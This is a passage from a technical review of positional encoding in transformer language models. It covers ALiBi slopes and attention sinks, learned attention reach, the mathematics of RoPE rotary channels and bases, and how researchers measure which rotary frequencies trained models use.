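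Somewhat steeper heads can still form sinks over short distances. Schallon lists results for head 5, which has a slope of 1/8, in 18 layers of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The head gave the first token more than half its weight in four of those layers, and between 17% and 48% in the other 14. With this slope, the first token needs an advantage of 5.9 nats when the query is at position 30, but 65 nats at position 500. The reported figures average over all queries, including early ones close to the first token. If the penalty limits these heads, their sinks should fade as the text gets longer. Plotting the first token's weight against the query's position would test this.

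### Removing the sinks without changing the slopes

Schallon also tried to repair the 1.7-billion-parameter model. The first round of the procedure gave 108 heads in the upper band new random query, key and value weights and set their output weights to zero, so they contributed nothing at first. It then trained only these heads. All 108 were free of sinks by the third epoch (pass through the training data), both with a specially chosen corpus and with C4, a collection of ordinary web text. Training the same kind of heads without new random weights removed no sinks in 15 epochs.

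The slopes stayed the same throughout, so a flat slope is not enough to cause a sink. The original sinks also depended on the queries and keys that BLOOM had learned. But the repair is weaker evidence about whether flat heads tend to develop sinks. A head with small random queries and keys spreads its attention widely, so most of the sinks should have disappeared as soon as the weights were replaced. They did not return during a short period of further training, but the C4 run used only about 541,000 tokens, far fewer than pretraining, and the surrounding network was already trained.

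A second pass treated the sinks that remained elsewhere, leaving 379 of the 384 heads healthy by Schallon's criteria, compared with 242 originally. The effect on prediction was mixed. On the chosen corpus, perplexity fell from 16.99 to 15.10 after both passes. On other text, the results depended on what the repaired heads had been trained on:

| Test text | Original model | Repaired with chosen corpus | Repaired with C4 |
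|---|---|---|---|
| 12 varied prompts | 21.45 | 28.76 | 29.59 |
| 50 unseen C4 texts | 32.42 | 74.11 | 29.30 |

Each repaired model improved on text like its training data and got worse on other text. Schallon interprets this as specialisation rather than a loss of capacity. However, ordinary fine-tuning often has the same effect, so the gains don't show that the sinks were holding the model back. Replacing healthy heads along with the sinks lowered perplexity on the chosen text even further, to 12.70, before overfitting raised it again. This makes it even harder to attribute the improvement to removing the sinks.

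### Mixed slopes and human reading times

ALiBi's slopes also affect how well a model predicts human reading times. Clark, Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Linear Recency Bias During Training Improves Transformers' Fit to Reading Times*, trained small models with two layers of four heads each on about two billion tokens. The standard slopes for four heads are 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256. For each word in six collections of reading data, they calculated the model's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the word. People tend to read surprising words more slowly, so the researchers measured how much adding surprisal improved a statistical model of reading times that already included factors such as word length and frequency. Higher numbers in the table mean a better fit.

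| Model | Improvement in log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| RoPE, no penalty | 2,149 |
| Mixed ALiBi slopes during training | 2,553 |
| Mixed ALiBi slopes added to the RoPE model after training | 2,088 |
| Slope 1/256 in every head | 2,129 |
| Slope 1/64 in every head | 2,156 |
| Slope 1/16 in every head | 2,146 |
| Slope 1/4 in every head | 2,277 |
| Slope 1 in every head | 2,288 |
| Slope 4 in every head | 2,136 |
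| Slope 16 in every head | 2,047 |

The best single slope improved on the RoPE model by 139, and the mixture improved on it by 404. The same mixture made the fit worse when Clark and colleagues added it only after training. This is consistent with queries and keys adapting to the penalty, but the comparison is confounded because the model trained with ALiBi had no rotary encoding, while the other model kept it.

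The mixture's advantage is also uneven. About 60% of its gain over RoPE comes from two overlapping measures of how 14 people read one Agatha Christie novel. On first-pass reading times for a set of newspaper editorials, the mixture did no better than RoPE. Each setting had only one trained model, so chance differences between training runs may account for some of the smaller gaps in the table.

To explain the benefit, Clark and colleagues measured how much weight each head gives to related words in a set of annotated stories. They averaged the weight from a verb or similar word to its first argument (such as its subject) and to its second argument (such as its object), and from a pronoun or similar expression to the earlier mention it refers to. Heads with steeper slopes gave more weight to both kinds of argument. For coreference, which often spans longer distances, the heads with slopes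 1/4 and 1/16 gave similar weight in the first layer, and the head with slope 1/16 gave the most in the second layer. Clark and colleagues suggest that varied slopes help the model track different kinds of dependency.

These weights include the penalty, which would produce much the same pattern by itself. With equal content scores in a long text, a head with slope m gives a key at distance r a weight of (1 − e^(−m)) e^(−mr). Of the four heads, the one with slope 1/4 gives the most weight to keys up to 6 tokens away, the one with slope 1/16 to keys 7 to 29 tokens away, the one with slope 1/64 to keys 30 to 117 tokens away, and the flattest to keys beyond that. An untrained model would therefore also link verbs to nearby arguments most strongly in its steepest head, and link more distant mentions most strongly in flatter heads.

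The pattern follows the slopes, so it is not evidence that any head learned to look for subjects or antecedents. The difference between the layers is more informative. Both layers have the same slopes and the same distances between related words, so the penalty alone cannot explain why the head with slope 1/16 leads for coreference only in the second layer. To test for learning directly, one could compare the content score of each related word with the scores of unrelated words at the same distance in the same head.

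### Heads that learn their own reach

ALiBi imposes a mixture of local and long-range heads. We can see whether such a mixture would arise anyway by looking at models that learn how far back each head can attend. In *Adaptive Attention Span in Transformers*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) gave each head a window that leaves attention weights unchanged up to a learned distance z, then reduces them steadily to zero over the next 32 positions. Every head started with z at zero.

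In a 12-layer character-level model, the windows varied widely after training. All heads in the lowest five layers stayed at the minimum of 32 characters, while a few in the higher layers reached several thousand. Since all heads began with the same window, this spread was learned. But the training objective penalized long windows, so the short ones are partly a result of that penalty. In a version that allowed windows of up to 8,192 characters, the researchers had to weaken the penalty because no window was growing beyond about 4,000. The few very long windows are better evidence of what the heads learned, since they grew despite the penalty.

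A later design removes that pressure. *Forgetting Transformer* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) gives each head a forget gate, which computes a number f between 0 and 1 from each token. A key's score falls by that token's −ln f for every token after the key, up to and including the query's. If f were always e^(−m), this would be ALiBi with slope m, so a slope of 1/4 corresponds to a gate value of 0.78 and a slope of 1/256 to 0.996. Because f depends on the token, a single token with a very low f can stop the head from attending to anything before that token.

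These gates start centred on one half in every head, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.69, almost as steep as the steepest slope in BLOOM. The training objective doesn't directly reward a short or long reach. Yet the trained models contained both heads with strong decay, which attended locally, and heads with weak decay, which attended to the whole context.

Lin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Computation Pruning for the Forgetting Transformer*, measured how common each kind of head was. Their method skips the parts of the attention calculation where decay makes the weights negligible, and guarantees that the skipped weights total less than 0.00005 for any query. In a model with 760 million parameters and a context of about 4,000 tokens, the heads fell into two groups. The method could skip most of the calculation for the local heads and little or none for the others.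 Most heads were local, including every head in the first two layers.

This measure avoids the problem with ordinary locality scores because it is based only on the decay and allows for the largest content scores the head could produce. A head classified as local cannot attend to distant tokens, whatever they contain, but one classified as global may still attend locally because of its queries and keys.

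A mixture of local and long-range heads can therefore arise from a uniform start, without a rule that assigns each head its reach. But the training setup favored local heads to some extent, because the models had no other positional encoding and the gates also had to help track word order. In a smaller version of the model, removing the gates without adding RoPE raised perplexity from 6.62 to 7.40. With RoPE present from the start, fewer heads might have become local.

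The result also depends on gates that respond to the text. Lin and colleagues tried a learned constant gate in each head, which amounts to ALiBi with trainable slopes. Starting every head's gate at one half failed, and they had to spread out the starting values, much as ALiBi's schedule does. In every comparison, models with gates that respond to the text predicted it better than models with learned constant or fixed gates.

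The learned mixtures differ from ALiBi's in which layers contain the local heads. Adaptive windows and forget gates both made the lowest layers entirely local, though neither produced a simple increase in reach from layer to layer. ALiBi repeats the same slopes in every layer, so every layer has some heads that can reach thousands of tokens back and others confined to the most recent few.

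## Calculating how each rotary channel responds to distance

RoPE's frequencies, like ALiBi's slopes, are fixed, so we can calculate in advance how fast each channel rotates with distance. Whether that rotation raises or lowers an attention score depends on the query and key.

### One channel

Take a channel with frequency ω, where the query has coordinates (q₁, q₂) and the key has coordinates (k₁, k₂). RoPE turns the query at position i through the angle ωi and the key at position j through ωj. Turning both vectors back by ωj does not change their dot product. The key is then where it started, and the query has turned through ω(i − j), or ωr. The dot product therefore depends on position only through the distance r:

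A cos(ωr) + B sin(ωr), where A = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ and B = q₁k₂ − q₂k₁.

A is the ordinary dot product, which is also the channel's value at distance 0. Both A and B come from the learned query and key, and ωr comes from the encoding. An equivalent form is easier to picture:

|q| |k| cos(ωr − φ),

where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the two vectors in this channel and φ is the angle from the query to the key. The value peaks at the distance where the query has turned through exactly φ and lines up with the key. It peaks again after every full turn.

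The channel's value therefore never exceeds |q| |k| in size, and it changes by at most ω |q| |k| per token of distance. Suppose |q| |k| is 10 nats after the usual division by √d. A channel with a frequency of 1 can then change the score by up to 9.6 nats from one token to the next, while one with a frequency of 0.0001 can change it by at most 0.001 nats.

The head's attention score adds up all its channels:

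aᵢⱼ = (1/√d) Σₙ |qₙ| |kₙ| cos(ωₙr − φₙ).

At distance 0, this is the score the head would give with no positional encoding. At other distances, position and content are multiplied within each channel, so there is no separate positional term to subtract as there is in ALiBi.

### The list of frequencies

A head with d dimensions has d/2 channels, and channel n has the frequency

ωₙ = b^(−2(n−1)/d), for n from 1 to d/2.

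*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced RoPE with a base b of 10,000. The first channel rotates one radian per token regardless of the base, and each later channel rotates more slowly than the previous one by a constant factor. In a 128-dimensional head at base 10,000, each channel takes about 15% longer to complete a turn than the previous one.

Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, describe a frequency ω by two lengths, its *unambiguous range* and its *resolution*. Both are based on the contrast 1 − cos(ωr), which measures how much the channel separates distance r from distance 0. The unambiguous range is π/ω, the distance at which the channel has turned half a circle. The contrast grows up to that distance and then shrinks, so a longer distance can give the same contrast as a shorter one. The resolution is the shortest distance at which the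 contrast reaches a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the channel reaches it after a sixth of a turn.

The table gives these lengths, in tokens, for five of the 64 channels in a 128-dimensional head. The last column shows the effect of a larger base.

| Channel | Frequency, base 10,000 | Full turn | Unambiguous range | Resolution | Full turn, base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 6.3 |
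| 17 | 0.1 | 63 | 31 | 10 | 167 |
| 33 | 0.01 | 628 | 314 | 105 | 4,443 |
| 49 | 0.001 | 6,283 | 3,142 | 1,047 | 118,000 |
| 64 | 0.000115 | 54,400 | 27,200 | 9,070 | 2.56 million |

No single channel has both a long range and a fine resolution, because both lengths are proportional to 1/ω. But a head can combine channels, using a slow one for the rough distance and a fast one for the exact offset. A channel's range is only the length of the longest stretch over which its value can rise or fall steadily, and where that stretch begins depends on φ.

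The number of channels that count as slow depends on the length of the text and the base. Over 4,096 tokens at base 10,000, 14 of the 64 channels turn less than half a circle, and the slowest turns only 27 degrees. At base 500,000, 29 channels turn less than half a circle, and the slowest turns about half a degree. Over 32,768 tokens, every channel turns at least half a circle at base 10,000, but 18 still turn less than that at base 500,000. Changing the base barely affects the fastest channels. In *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, Wu, Du and Peng (2026) calculate that over 32,768 tokens at base 500,000, the fastest channel completes more than 5,215 turns and the slowest about a hundredth of one.

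*Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (2023) uses a similar cutoff of one full turn and calls it the *critical dimension*. With Llama 2's base of 10,000 and training length of 4,096, 46 channels complete at least one turn during training, while the other 18, which hold 36 of the 128 dimensions, do not.

### Dimension order is not frequency order

The formula numbers channels from fastest to slowest, but the dimensions of a stored query or key usually follow a different order. The original design pairs adjacent dimensions to form each channel. Much current code instead pairs one dimension from each half of the vector, as *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) notes that Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 pair dimension j with dimension j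 + d/2.

With 128 dimensions numbered from zero, the fastest channel then consists of dimensions 0 and 64, and the slowest of dimensions 63 and 127. Dimension 64 turns one radian per token, while its neighbour, dimension 63, is in the slowest channel. A plot of key size against raw dimension number shows every band twice, once in each half.

The mistake matters most in experiments that remove dimensions. A researcher who wants to remove the 16 slowest channels might set the last 32 dimensions to zero, but under this pairing those dimensions contain one coordinate from each of the 32 slowest channels. The experiment would damage twice as many channels as intended and remove none completely. It would also lack a well-defined meaning, because under RoPE only whole channels have one.

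Running the model's own rotary code at position 1 on a vector with a 1 in one dimension and zeros elsewhere shows which dimension that one is paired with and the pair's frequency, ω. The output has cos ω in the original dimension and ±sin ω in its partner.

### Why developers raised the base

Llama 2 kept the original base of 10,000 with a context of 4,096 tokens. Llama 3 used 500,000 with 8,192 tokens, and version 0.2 of Mistral 7B used 1,000,000 with 32,768. In one of the experiments behind this change, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (*Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models*, 2023) continued training Llama 2 on long texts, then asked it to repeat the first sentence of its input. With the original base, the model failed beyond about 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, even after extensive training. With a base of 500,000, a 7-billion-parameter version maintained its performance across the full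 32,768 tokens.

Xiong and colleagues blamed the failure on RoPE itself, which they thought lowered the scores of distant tokens too much. *Code Llama* (2023) gives the same reason for choosing a base of 1,000,000. But reducing the decay was not enough in Xiong and colleagues' own experiment. They also tried *position interpolation*, which slows every channel by the same factor and, on their own plot, also reduces the decay. Its perplexity on books was close to that of the larger base (6.341 against 6.323, compared with 6.548 for unmodified RoPE), but it did worse on first-sentence retrieval. Interpolation slows the fast channels, which makes nearby positions harder to distinguish, whereas a larger base leaves the fastest channel unchanged and slows the others by factors that increase toward the slowest channel.

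Another explanation is that a channel that turns only 27 degrees in training reaches angles on longer texts that the model has never seen. One widely used rule for extending the context s times therefore multiplies the base by s^(d/(d−2)), which makes the slowest channel take exactly s times as long to turn. For an eightfold extension of Llama 2, the rule gives a base of about 83,000, far below the 500,000 that Xiong and colleagues used.

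Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length*, show that avoiding unfamiliar angles is not enough either. They extended Llama 2 to 32,000 tokens with two sets of frequencies, neither of which produced unfamiliar angles. On a retrieval test at 30,000 tokens, one model scored 0.27 and the other 0.00. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 with a base of only 500, so that every channel completed a turn within the original training length. This model's perplexity stayed low up to 128,000 tokens, but it could not retrieve facts from even 1,000 tokens back.

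Men and colleagues attribute these failures to difficulty matching content. They compare the expected score of a key nearly identical to the query with that of a random key. If all the components are independent and have the same variance, the similar key's advantage at distance r is proportional to the sum of cos(ωₙr) over all channels. They calculated that the smallest base that keeps this sum at or above zero throughout the context is about 27,000 for 4,000 tokens, 640,000 for 32,000, and 7.8 million for 128,000. A 2-billion-parameter model they trained from scratch with a base of 100 could retrieve information from only about the last 500 tokens of its 4,096-token context.

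These limits are a rough guide. Llama 2's base was too small for its own context by this calculation, and Men and colleagues point out that stacked layers can reach further than one layer. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) compared larger bases while extending a model from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Bases of 2 million and 4 million worked about equally well, and 8 million brought no consistent gain.

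Barbero and colleagues also use content matching to explain why a larger base helps. They argue that it makes the slow channels turn less over a long text, so a query and key that match in those channels continue to match. They reject the idea, which goes back to *RoFormer*, that RoPE generally makes scores decay with distance.

### The argument for long-term decay

Su and colleagues proved an upper limit on the size of the attention score. Before rotation, each channel n contributes a complex number hₙ, whose length is |qₙ| |kₙ|. Rotation multiplies it by an arrow of length one at the angle ωₙr. If Sₙ is the sum of the first n arrows, rearranging the total shows that the score, before division by √d, is no larger in size than

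max |hₙ₊₁ − hₙ| × (|S₁| + |S₂| + … + |S_(d/2)|).

The maximum covers all the jumps between neighbouring channels, including the one from the last channel to zero. At distance 0 all the arrows point the same way, so their sums are long, but at greater distances they point in different directions and partly cancel. Su and colleagues' plot shows the average length of Sₙ falling, with some wobbles, to around 8 at a distance of 250 tokens.

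This limit does not prove that attention must decay, although *Beyond Sequential Distance* (2026) still presents it as proof. A score can rise while its upper limit falls, as long as it stays below the limit. The limit applies to the score's absolute value, so a negative score can also rise towards zero as the limit falls.

Su and colleagues' limit is usually too loose to matter. If each of 64 channels contributes at most 1, no score can exceed 64 at any distance. With an average |Sₙ| of 8, their limit is 512 times the largest jump between neighbouring channels' contributions, so it improves on 64 only if every jump is smaller than 1/8. The contributions must therefore change gradually across channels and fade out towards the slowest. Even when the query and key are identical and every channel contributes 1, the limit is 512, because the drop from the slowest channel's contribution to zero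 counts as a jump of 1.

Identical queries and keys do make the score decline with distance, though. If every entry of both vectors is 1, φ is zero in every channel and the score is proportional to the mean of cos(ωₙr). Xiong and colleagues plotted the decay for this case.

| Distance | Mean cosine, base 10,000 | Mean cosine, base 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
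| 100 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.49 |

In a 128-dimensional head, such vectors have a score of 11.3 nats at distance 0. With a rotary base of 10,000, a key one token away scores 9.2 nats higher than the same key 1,000 tokens away, so its attention weight is nearly 10,000 times as large.

The decline is roughly logarithmic. At distance r, channels with frequencies well below 1/r have hardly turned and still contribute almost fully, while the contributions of faster channels largely cancel. Because the frequencies are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in distance moves the same number of channels from the first group to the second. *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning* (2026) derives this result on the assumption that the query and key are aligned about equally in all channels. For distances well above 1 and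 well below the base, the mean cosine is close to

1 − (ln r + 0.58) / ln b.

A tenfold increase in distance therefore lowers it by about 0.25 at base 10,000 and 0.18 at base 500,000.

*Beyond Real* (2025) identifies this smooth curve as a cosine integral. The curve smooths over irregularities in the actual sum over channels. At base 10,000 and distance 100, the curve gives 0.44, while the sum over 64 channels gives 0.48. At distance 99 the sum is only 0.43, so moving the key one token further away raises its score even when the vectors are perfectly aligned.

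### Queries and keys that favour distance

The survey *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026) notes that the attention score for an arbitrary query and key does not necessarily fall as the distance between them grows. Barbero and colleagues give two proofs that support this.

The first proof assumes that the query and key are independent random vectors, with every entry drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating such a key doesn't change its distribution, so the distribution of scores is the same at every distance. Its mean is zero because the query and key are independent and each averages to zero, and its standard deviation is 1 nat after the scores are divided by √d. Barbero and colleagues likewise saw no clear decay in a simulation that used one random query and one random key at every position.

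Random vectors are a reasonable model of an untrained head, but not of a trained one. The result shows that RoPE, unlike a steep ALiBi slope, gives an untrained head no average preference for nearby tokens. The second proof covers what a head can learn.

Choose any nonzero query and any distance R. Build a key by turning each channel of the query forward through the angle ωₙR, so that φₙ = ωₙR. If this key appears at every position, its score at distance r is proportional to

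Σₙ |qₙ|² cos(ωₙ(r − R)).

At r = R, every cosine equals 1, so the score is at its maximum. No other whole-number distance reaches this maximum, because ωₙ(r − R) would have to be an integer multiple of 2π in every channel the query uses, and the standard frequencies are not rational multiples of π.

The next table applies this to an all-ones query and two keys at base 10,000. One key points in the opposite direction to the query, and the other is built so that its score peaks at distance 100. The values are fractions of the highest possible score.

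| Distance | Opposite key | Key built to peak at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.48 |
| 1 | −0.97 | 0.43 |
| 10 | −0.67 | 0.45 |
| 100 | −0.48 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | −0.16 | 0.19 |

The second key has the same decay curve as an identical key, but centred on distance 100 instead of 0. With vectors of this length, the peak is not sharp. A key at distance 99 or 101 scores only 0.34 nats lower than one at distance 100, so it receives about 71% as much weight. Sharpening the peak requires longer vectors or more emphasis on the fast channels.

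The opposite key's score rises steadily over the distances in the table. It is 9.2 nats higher at 1,000 tokens than at one token, while an identical key's score falls by the same amount. A single channel can show the same effect on a smaller scale. With a query of (1, 0), a key of (0, 1) and a frequency of 0.001, the channel's value is sin(0.001r), which rises for the first 1,571 tokens.

Such misaligned pairs also occur in trained models. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) reports that trained queries and keys tend to cluster on opposite sides of the origin, which makes their average dot product negative. The first token's key lies near the origin, so its score is close to zero. This is usually higher than the other tokens' negative scores, so the first token becomes an attention sink. On texts longer than those used in training, rotation spreads the clusters until they overlap. Some distant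 keys then get positive scores, and the sink loses its scoring advantage. Shen, Yin and colleagues, in *Why RoPE Struggles to Maintain Long-Term Decay in Long Sequences?*, similarly suggest that a high proportion of obtuse angles between queries and keys may explain why the expected decay breaks down on long inputs.

RoPE therefore fixes how sensitive each channel is to distance, while the learned queries and keys determine which distances score highest in a head. Recency can still arise as a side effect of learning to match content. *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)* (Wendler, 2025) works through a head whose queries and keys are identical copies of part of the token vector. If the same token appears repeatedly, the copy at distance 0 scores highest. Using only the slowest channel nearly removes this effect. At a frequency of 0.0001, a matching key 1,000 tokens back loses 0.5%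 of its score. A head that used all its channels to match content this way would favour recent matches much more strongly, even if its training never rewarded recency.

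## Measuring which rotary channels a trained model uses

The effect of RoPE on a trained head depends on how much each channel contributes to the attention score. These contributions are called the head's *frequency usage*. Researchers have measured frequency usage in several ways, but most of the measures can give a high score to a channel that has no effect on attention.

### Norms, weights and energy

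A channel's contribution to the score is at most |q| |k| / √d in magnitude. Barbero and colleagues therefore measured usage by the average length, or *norm*, of the query and of the key in each channel. Rotation does not change these norms, so they are the same before and after RoPE.

Query norms are hard to interpret without the matching key norms, and even the product of the two gives only an upper limit on a channel's contribution to the attention score. One head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. Barbero and colleagues report that in channel 119 of 128, ordinary tokens have queries close to (−4.1, 11.3) and keys close to (11.2, −3.5). These norms allow a contribution of up to 8.8 nats. The actual contribution is about −5.3 nats, but it is nearly the same for every ordinary key, so it cancels in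 the softmax. The channel affects attention through the start marker, whose key is about (−2.5, 1.3). This key has a quarter of the norm of the others but scores 6.9 nats higher in this channel. If it were the same as the others, the channel would have no effect on attention, even though its average key norm would be slightly higher.

A more direct measure would take one query at a time and calculate how much the channel's contribution varies from key to key.

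Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, started with a quicker check that needs no text, adding up the absolute values in each row of the query matrix W_Q. This sum leaves out the keys and the token vectors, and in Qwen2.5 it also leaves out a learned constant that the model adds to every query. Rotating a channel's two dimensions into each other can change the sum by up to 41%, although it makes no difference to the model if the keys are rotated the same way.

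Wu and colleagues define a channel's *energy* as the average of A² + B² over many pairs of tokens, where A and B are the coefficients of cos(ωr) and sin(ωr) in its contribution, and then divide it by the total over all channels. A² + B² equals |q|² |k|², so for any one pair, energy is the square of the upper limit on the channel's contribution, although they present it as a more direct measure than norms. Energy has the advantage of combining queries with keys, so scaling one up and the other down by the same factor doesn't change it. But it still counts contributions that cancel in the softmax, and squaring makes usage look more concentrated, since a channel with three times the amplitude has nine times the energy. None of these measures uses the angle φ between query and key, so none can show whether a channel favours near keys or distant ones.

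### Slow channels in Gemma 7B

Barbero and colleagues averaged the query and key norms of each rotary channel in Gemma 7B over ten Shakespeare quotations and the 16 heads of each layer. In every layer, the slow channels had much larger norms than the others. Fast channels had large norms mainly in the first and last layers. Within individual heads of the first layer, the large norms formed narrow bands, mostly among the slow channels. Two heads in that layer relied much more on fast channels, and both attend by position. Norms at the middle frequencies were small but not zero, and Barbero and colleagues caution that these channels may still play a role.

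Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. Its bands begin around channel 40 of 64, while Gemma's begin about 80% of the way down its list. Barbero and colleagues suggest that the frequencies at those points are close, at about 0.0001 radians per token in Llama and 0.0006 in Gemma. But their expression for Llama, 500,000^(−40/64), equals 0.00027, and Llama 3.1 also divides the frequencies of its slow channels by 8 to handle longer texts, which lowers the figure to about 0.00003, roughly a twentieth of Gemma's.

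The value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, had no such pattern in either model. Barbero and colleagues conclude that RoPE causes the pattern, and that training shrinks the fast and middle channels because they are of little use. The comparison makes it unlikely that the pattern comes from the order in which models store their dimensions. But values have a different function from queries and keys, so unrotated queries and keys would be a better control.

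### Bands in layers without RoPE

Llama 4 provides that control, because some of its layers use RoPE and others use no positional encoding. Oka and Hanafusa (2026), in *Probing Rotary Position Embeddings Through Frequency Entropy*, compared the two kinds of layer with a measure called Frequency Entropy. "Frequency" here means how quickly a channel's norm rises and falls from token to token, not the rotary frequency ω.

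Oka, Hanafusa and colleagues (2026), in *周波数エントロピーによる位置埋込みの解明*, set out the calculation:

1. Record the norm of the query in one channel at each of 4,096 positions.
2. Use a Fourier transform to split this series into frequencies, and calculate each frequency's share of the power, pₖ.
3. Calculate the entropy, −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, and divide it by its largest possible value. The result is 0 if all the power is at one frequency and 1 if it is spread evenly.

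One version, SpectrumFE, averages the power over seven overlapping windows of 1,024 tokens. It includes the constant part of the series, so it is low when the norm stays steady. The other, SequenceFE, analyses the whole text at once and leaves out the constant part. It is low when the norm rises and falls in a regular rhythm.

Frequency Entropy uses only shares of the power, so it does not measure the size of a channel's contribution. A channel whose norm stays at 0.1 gets the same value as one whose norm stays at 10. SpectrumFE picks out the high-norm bands because those bands are also steady. Rotation leaves norms unchanged, so any periodic pattern in them must come from the layer's input vectors and learned weights.

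In Llama 4 Scout, clear rhythms appeared in RoPE layers but were absent or rare in layers without RoPE. High-norm bands appeared in both kinds of layer and were more common in those without RoPE, so a band alone is not evidence of RoPE. Adam treats individual coordinates differently from other directions, which may help produce bands even where channel numbers have no built-in meaning. Retraining a model with a different RoPE base moves its bands to other channels, which is stronger evidence that RoPE affects them.

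Oka, Hanafusa and colleagues also weakened chosen channels in four trained models by multiplying their queries and keys by a factor between 0 and 1. Perplexity rose when they weakened channels with very low SpectrumFE, which include the bands. It hardly changed for channels with high SpectrumFE, and fell slightly for rhythmic ones. Reducing the contributions of both the high-SpectrumFE and rhythmic channels to 1% changed scores on three benchmarks by less than one point. The paper does not report how many channels each threshold selected, so the results do not show how much of a model is dispensable.

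The positions of the bands varied between layers, and the paper suggests this as a reason earlier work disagreed about whether fast or slow channels matter. This variation is compatible with Barbero and colleagues' results, since an average over many heads can favour slow channels even if some heads have bands elsewhere.

### Usage before training

Wu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with a randomly initialised copy. Before training, energy was nearly even across the channels, as expected, because initialisation draws the weights for every channel from the same distribution. After training, most of it was in a limited range of slow channels. The distribution was similar for general instructions and school maths problems, and varied little between prompts. Trained Llama 2 7B also concentrated its energy in slow channels on both kinds of text. So RoPE sets the frequencies, but training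 leads the model to use some more than others.

Oka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency Bands in RoPE*, saw a band form while they trained a model on Wikipedia text. The band was absent after the first pass through the data, had appeared by the sixth, and stayed at the same frequency until training ended.

### Matching a channel to the data

Wu and colleagues' explanation starts from the *dependency width*, W, which is the greatest distance at which an earlier token still matters for the prediction. They require a useful channel to have an unambiguous range, π/ω, of at least W. Among the channels that meet this requirement, they look for the one that best separates the relevant distances from distance 0, as measured by the average of 1 − cos(ωr). As long as ωr stays between 0 and π, this contrast grows with ω at every distance. The best channel is therefore the fastest one that still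 covers the whole width:

ω = π/W.

A width of 100 tokens gives a frequency of 0.031, and a width of 1,000 gives 0.0031. Language has dependencies of many widths, so the theory predicts that a language model will spread its energy over a range of channels.

The result depends on the requirement to cover W, which is an assumption. In the paper's main experiment, the relevance of earlier tokens falls linearly to zero at distance W. Without the requirement, the average contrast for such data would peak at 2π/W, twice the predicted frequency.

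For that experiment, Wu and colleagues generated sequences of 4,096 numbers, divided into blocks of equal length. Each block had a hidden value of +1 or −1, and each number was the hidden value plus random noise. They varied only the block length, from 32 to 2,048, which changed the distance over which the numbers were correlated. The task was always to output the number from 16 positions earlier. The models had two attention layers with one head each and nothing between them. Wu and colleagues summarised the second layer's channel usage by its *effective frequency*, the energy-weighted geometric mean of the channel frequencies.

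The effective frequency fell as the block length W grew. Fitting the curve c/W to the results gave c = 3.02, close to the predicted π. The fitted frequency is 0.094 for blocks of 32 and 0.0015 for blocks of 2,048, whereas spreading energy evenly over the original frequencies would give about 0.01. Training therefore moved usage towards fast channels for short blocks and slow channels for long ones, which a general drift towards slow channels could not explain.

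The close match with π is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models trained for only 200 steps and the relationship might change with longer training. The dependence on block length suggests that the models were estimating the hidden value from many numbers in the same block, but a model could solve the task perfectly by copying from 16 positions back, with the same channels for every block length. The effective frequency is also only a mean, so a head that uses only very fast and very slow channels can have the same value as one that uses only the middle channels.

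A second test used 12-layer language models, each trained on about 1.2 billion tokens of synthetic maths problems with two, five or ten operations. Problems with more operations had dependencies over longer distances, and the models trained on them used slower channels across their layers. This result supports the direction of the effect in a more realistic model but does not test the constant. Problems with more operations are also longer and harder, so the test did not vary width alone.

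### Does training length set the band?

Oka, Saito and colleagues propose a rule based on the training length, L. They find that cos(ωr) varies most over L tokens when the frequency is about 3.66/L, which gives 58% of a full turn over that length. When the dependency width W equals L, this frequency is only 16% above π/W, a difference of about one channel in a 128-dimensional head at base 10,000. Both explanations then predict nearly the same band location. But in the block experiment, channel usage changed while sequence length stayed fixed, so training length alone can't explain which channels a model uses.

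Oka, Saito and colleagues located a band by finding the channel with the largest key norm at each token, taking the most frequent such channel in each head, and averaging the channel numbers over all heads and layers. In five pretrained models, the averages were within about 20% of the predicted channel numbers. The errors in frequency are larger because channel numbers are logarithmic in frequency. In Qwen3, the rule predicts channel 43 and the measured average is 51, which corresponds to a frequency 5.4 times lower.

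Across the five models, the average channel turns about 0.7 to 3 radians over the training length. This fits Jonasson's (2025) finding in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* that unusually large query and key values tend to occur in channels that complete only part of a turn.

Oka, Saito and colleagues also trained 16-layer models with several lengths and bases. The table compares the measured averages with the channel numbers their formula gives for a 128-dimensional head.

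| Training length | Base equal to length: formula / measured | Base 10,000: formula / measured | Base 500,000: formula / measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 51 / 60.5 | 34 / 30.1 | 24 / 17.0 |
| 1,024 | 52 / 60.3 | 39 / 46.1 | 27 / 18.3 |
| 2,048 | 53 / 60.5 | 44 / 52.1 | 31 / 16.6 |

The paper checks the rule only where the base equals the training length. It lists a prediction of channel 59 for all three lengths, but its own formula gives 51 to 53. At base 10,000, longer training texts move the band to slower channels, as predicted. At base 500,000, the band hardly moves, and with 2,048 tokens the measured channel completes about 11 turns instead of the predicted 0.58.

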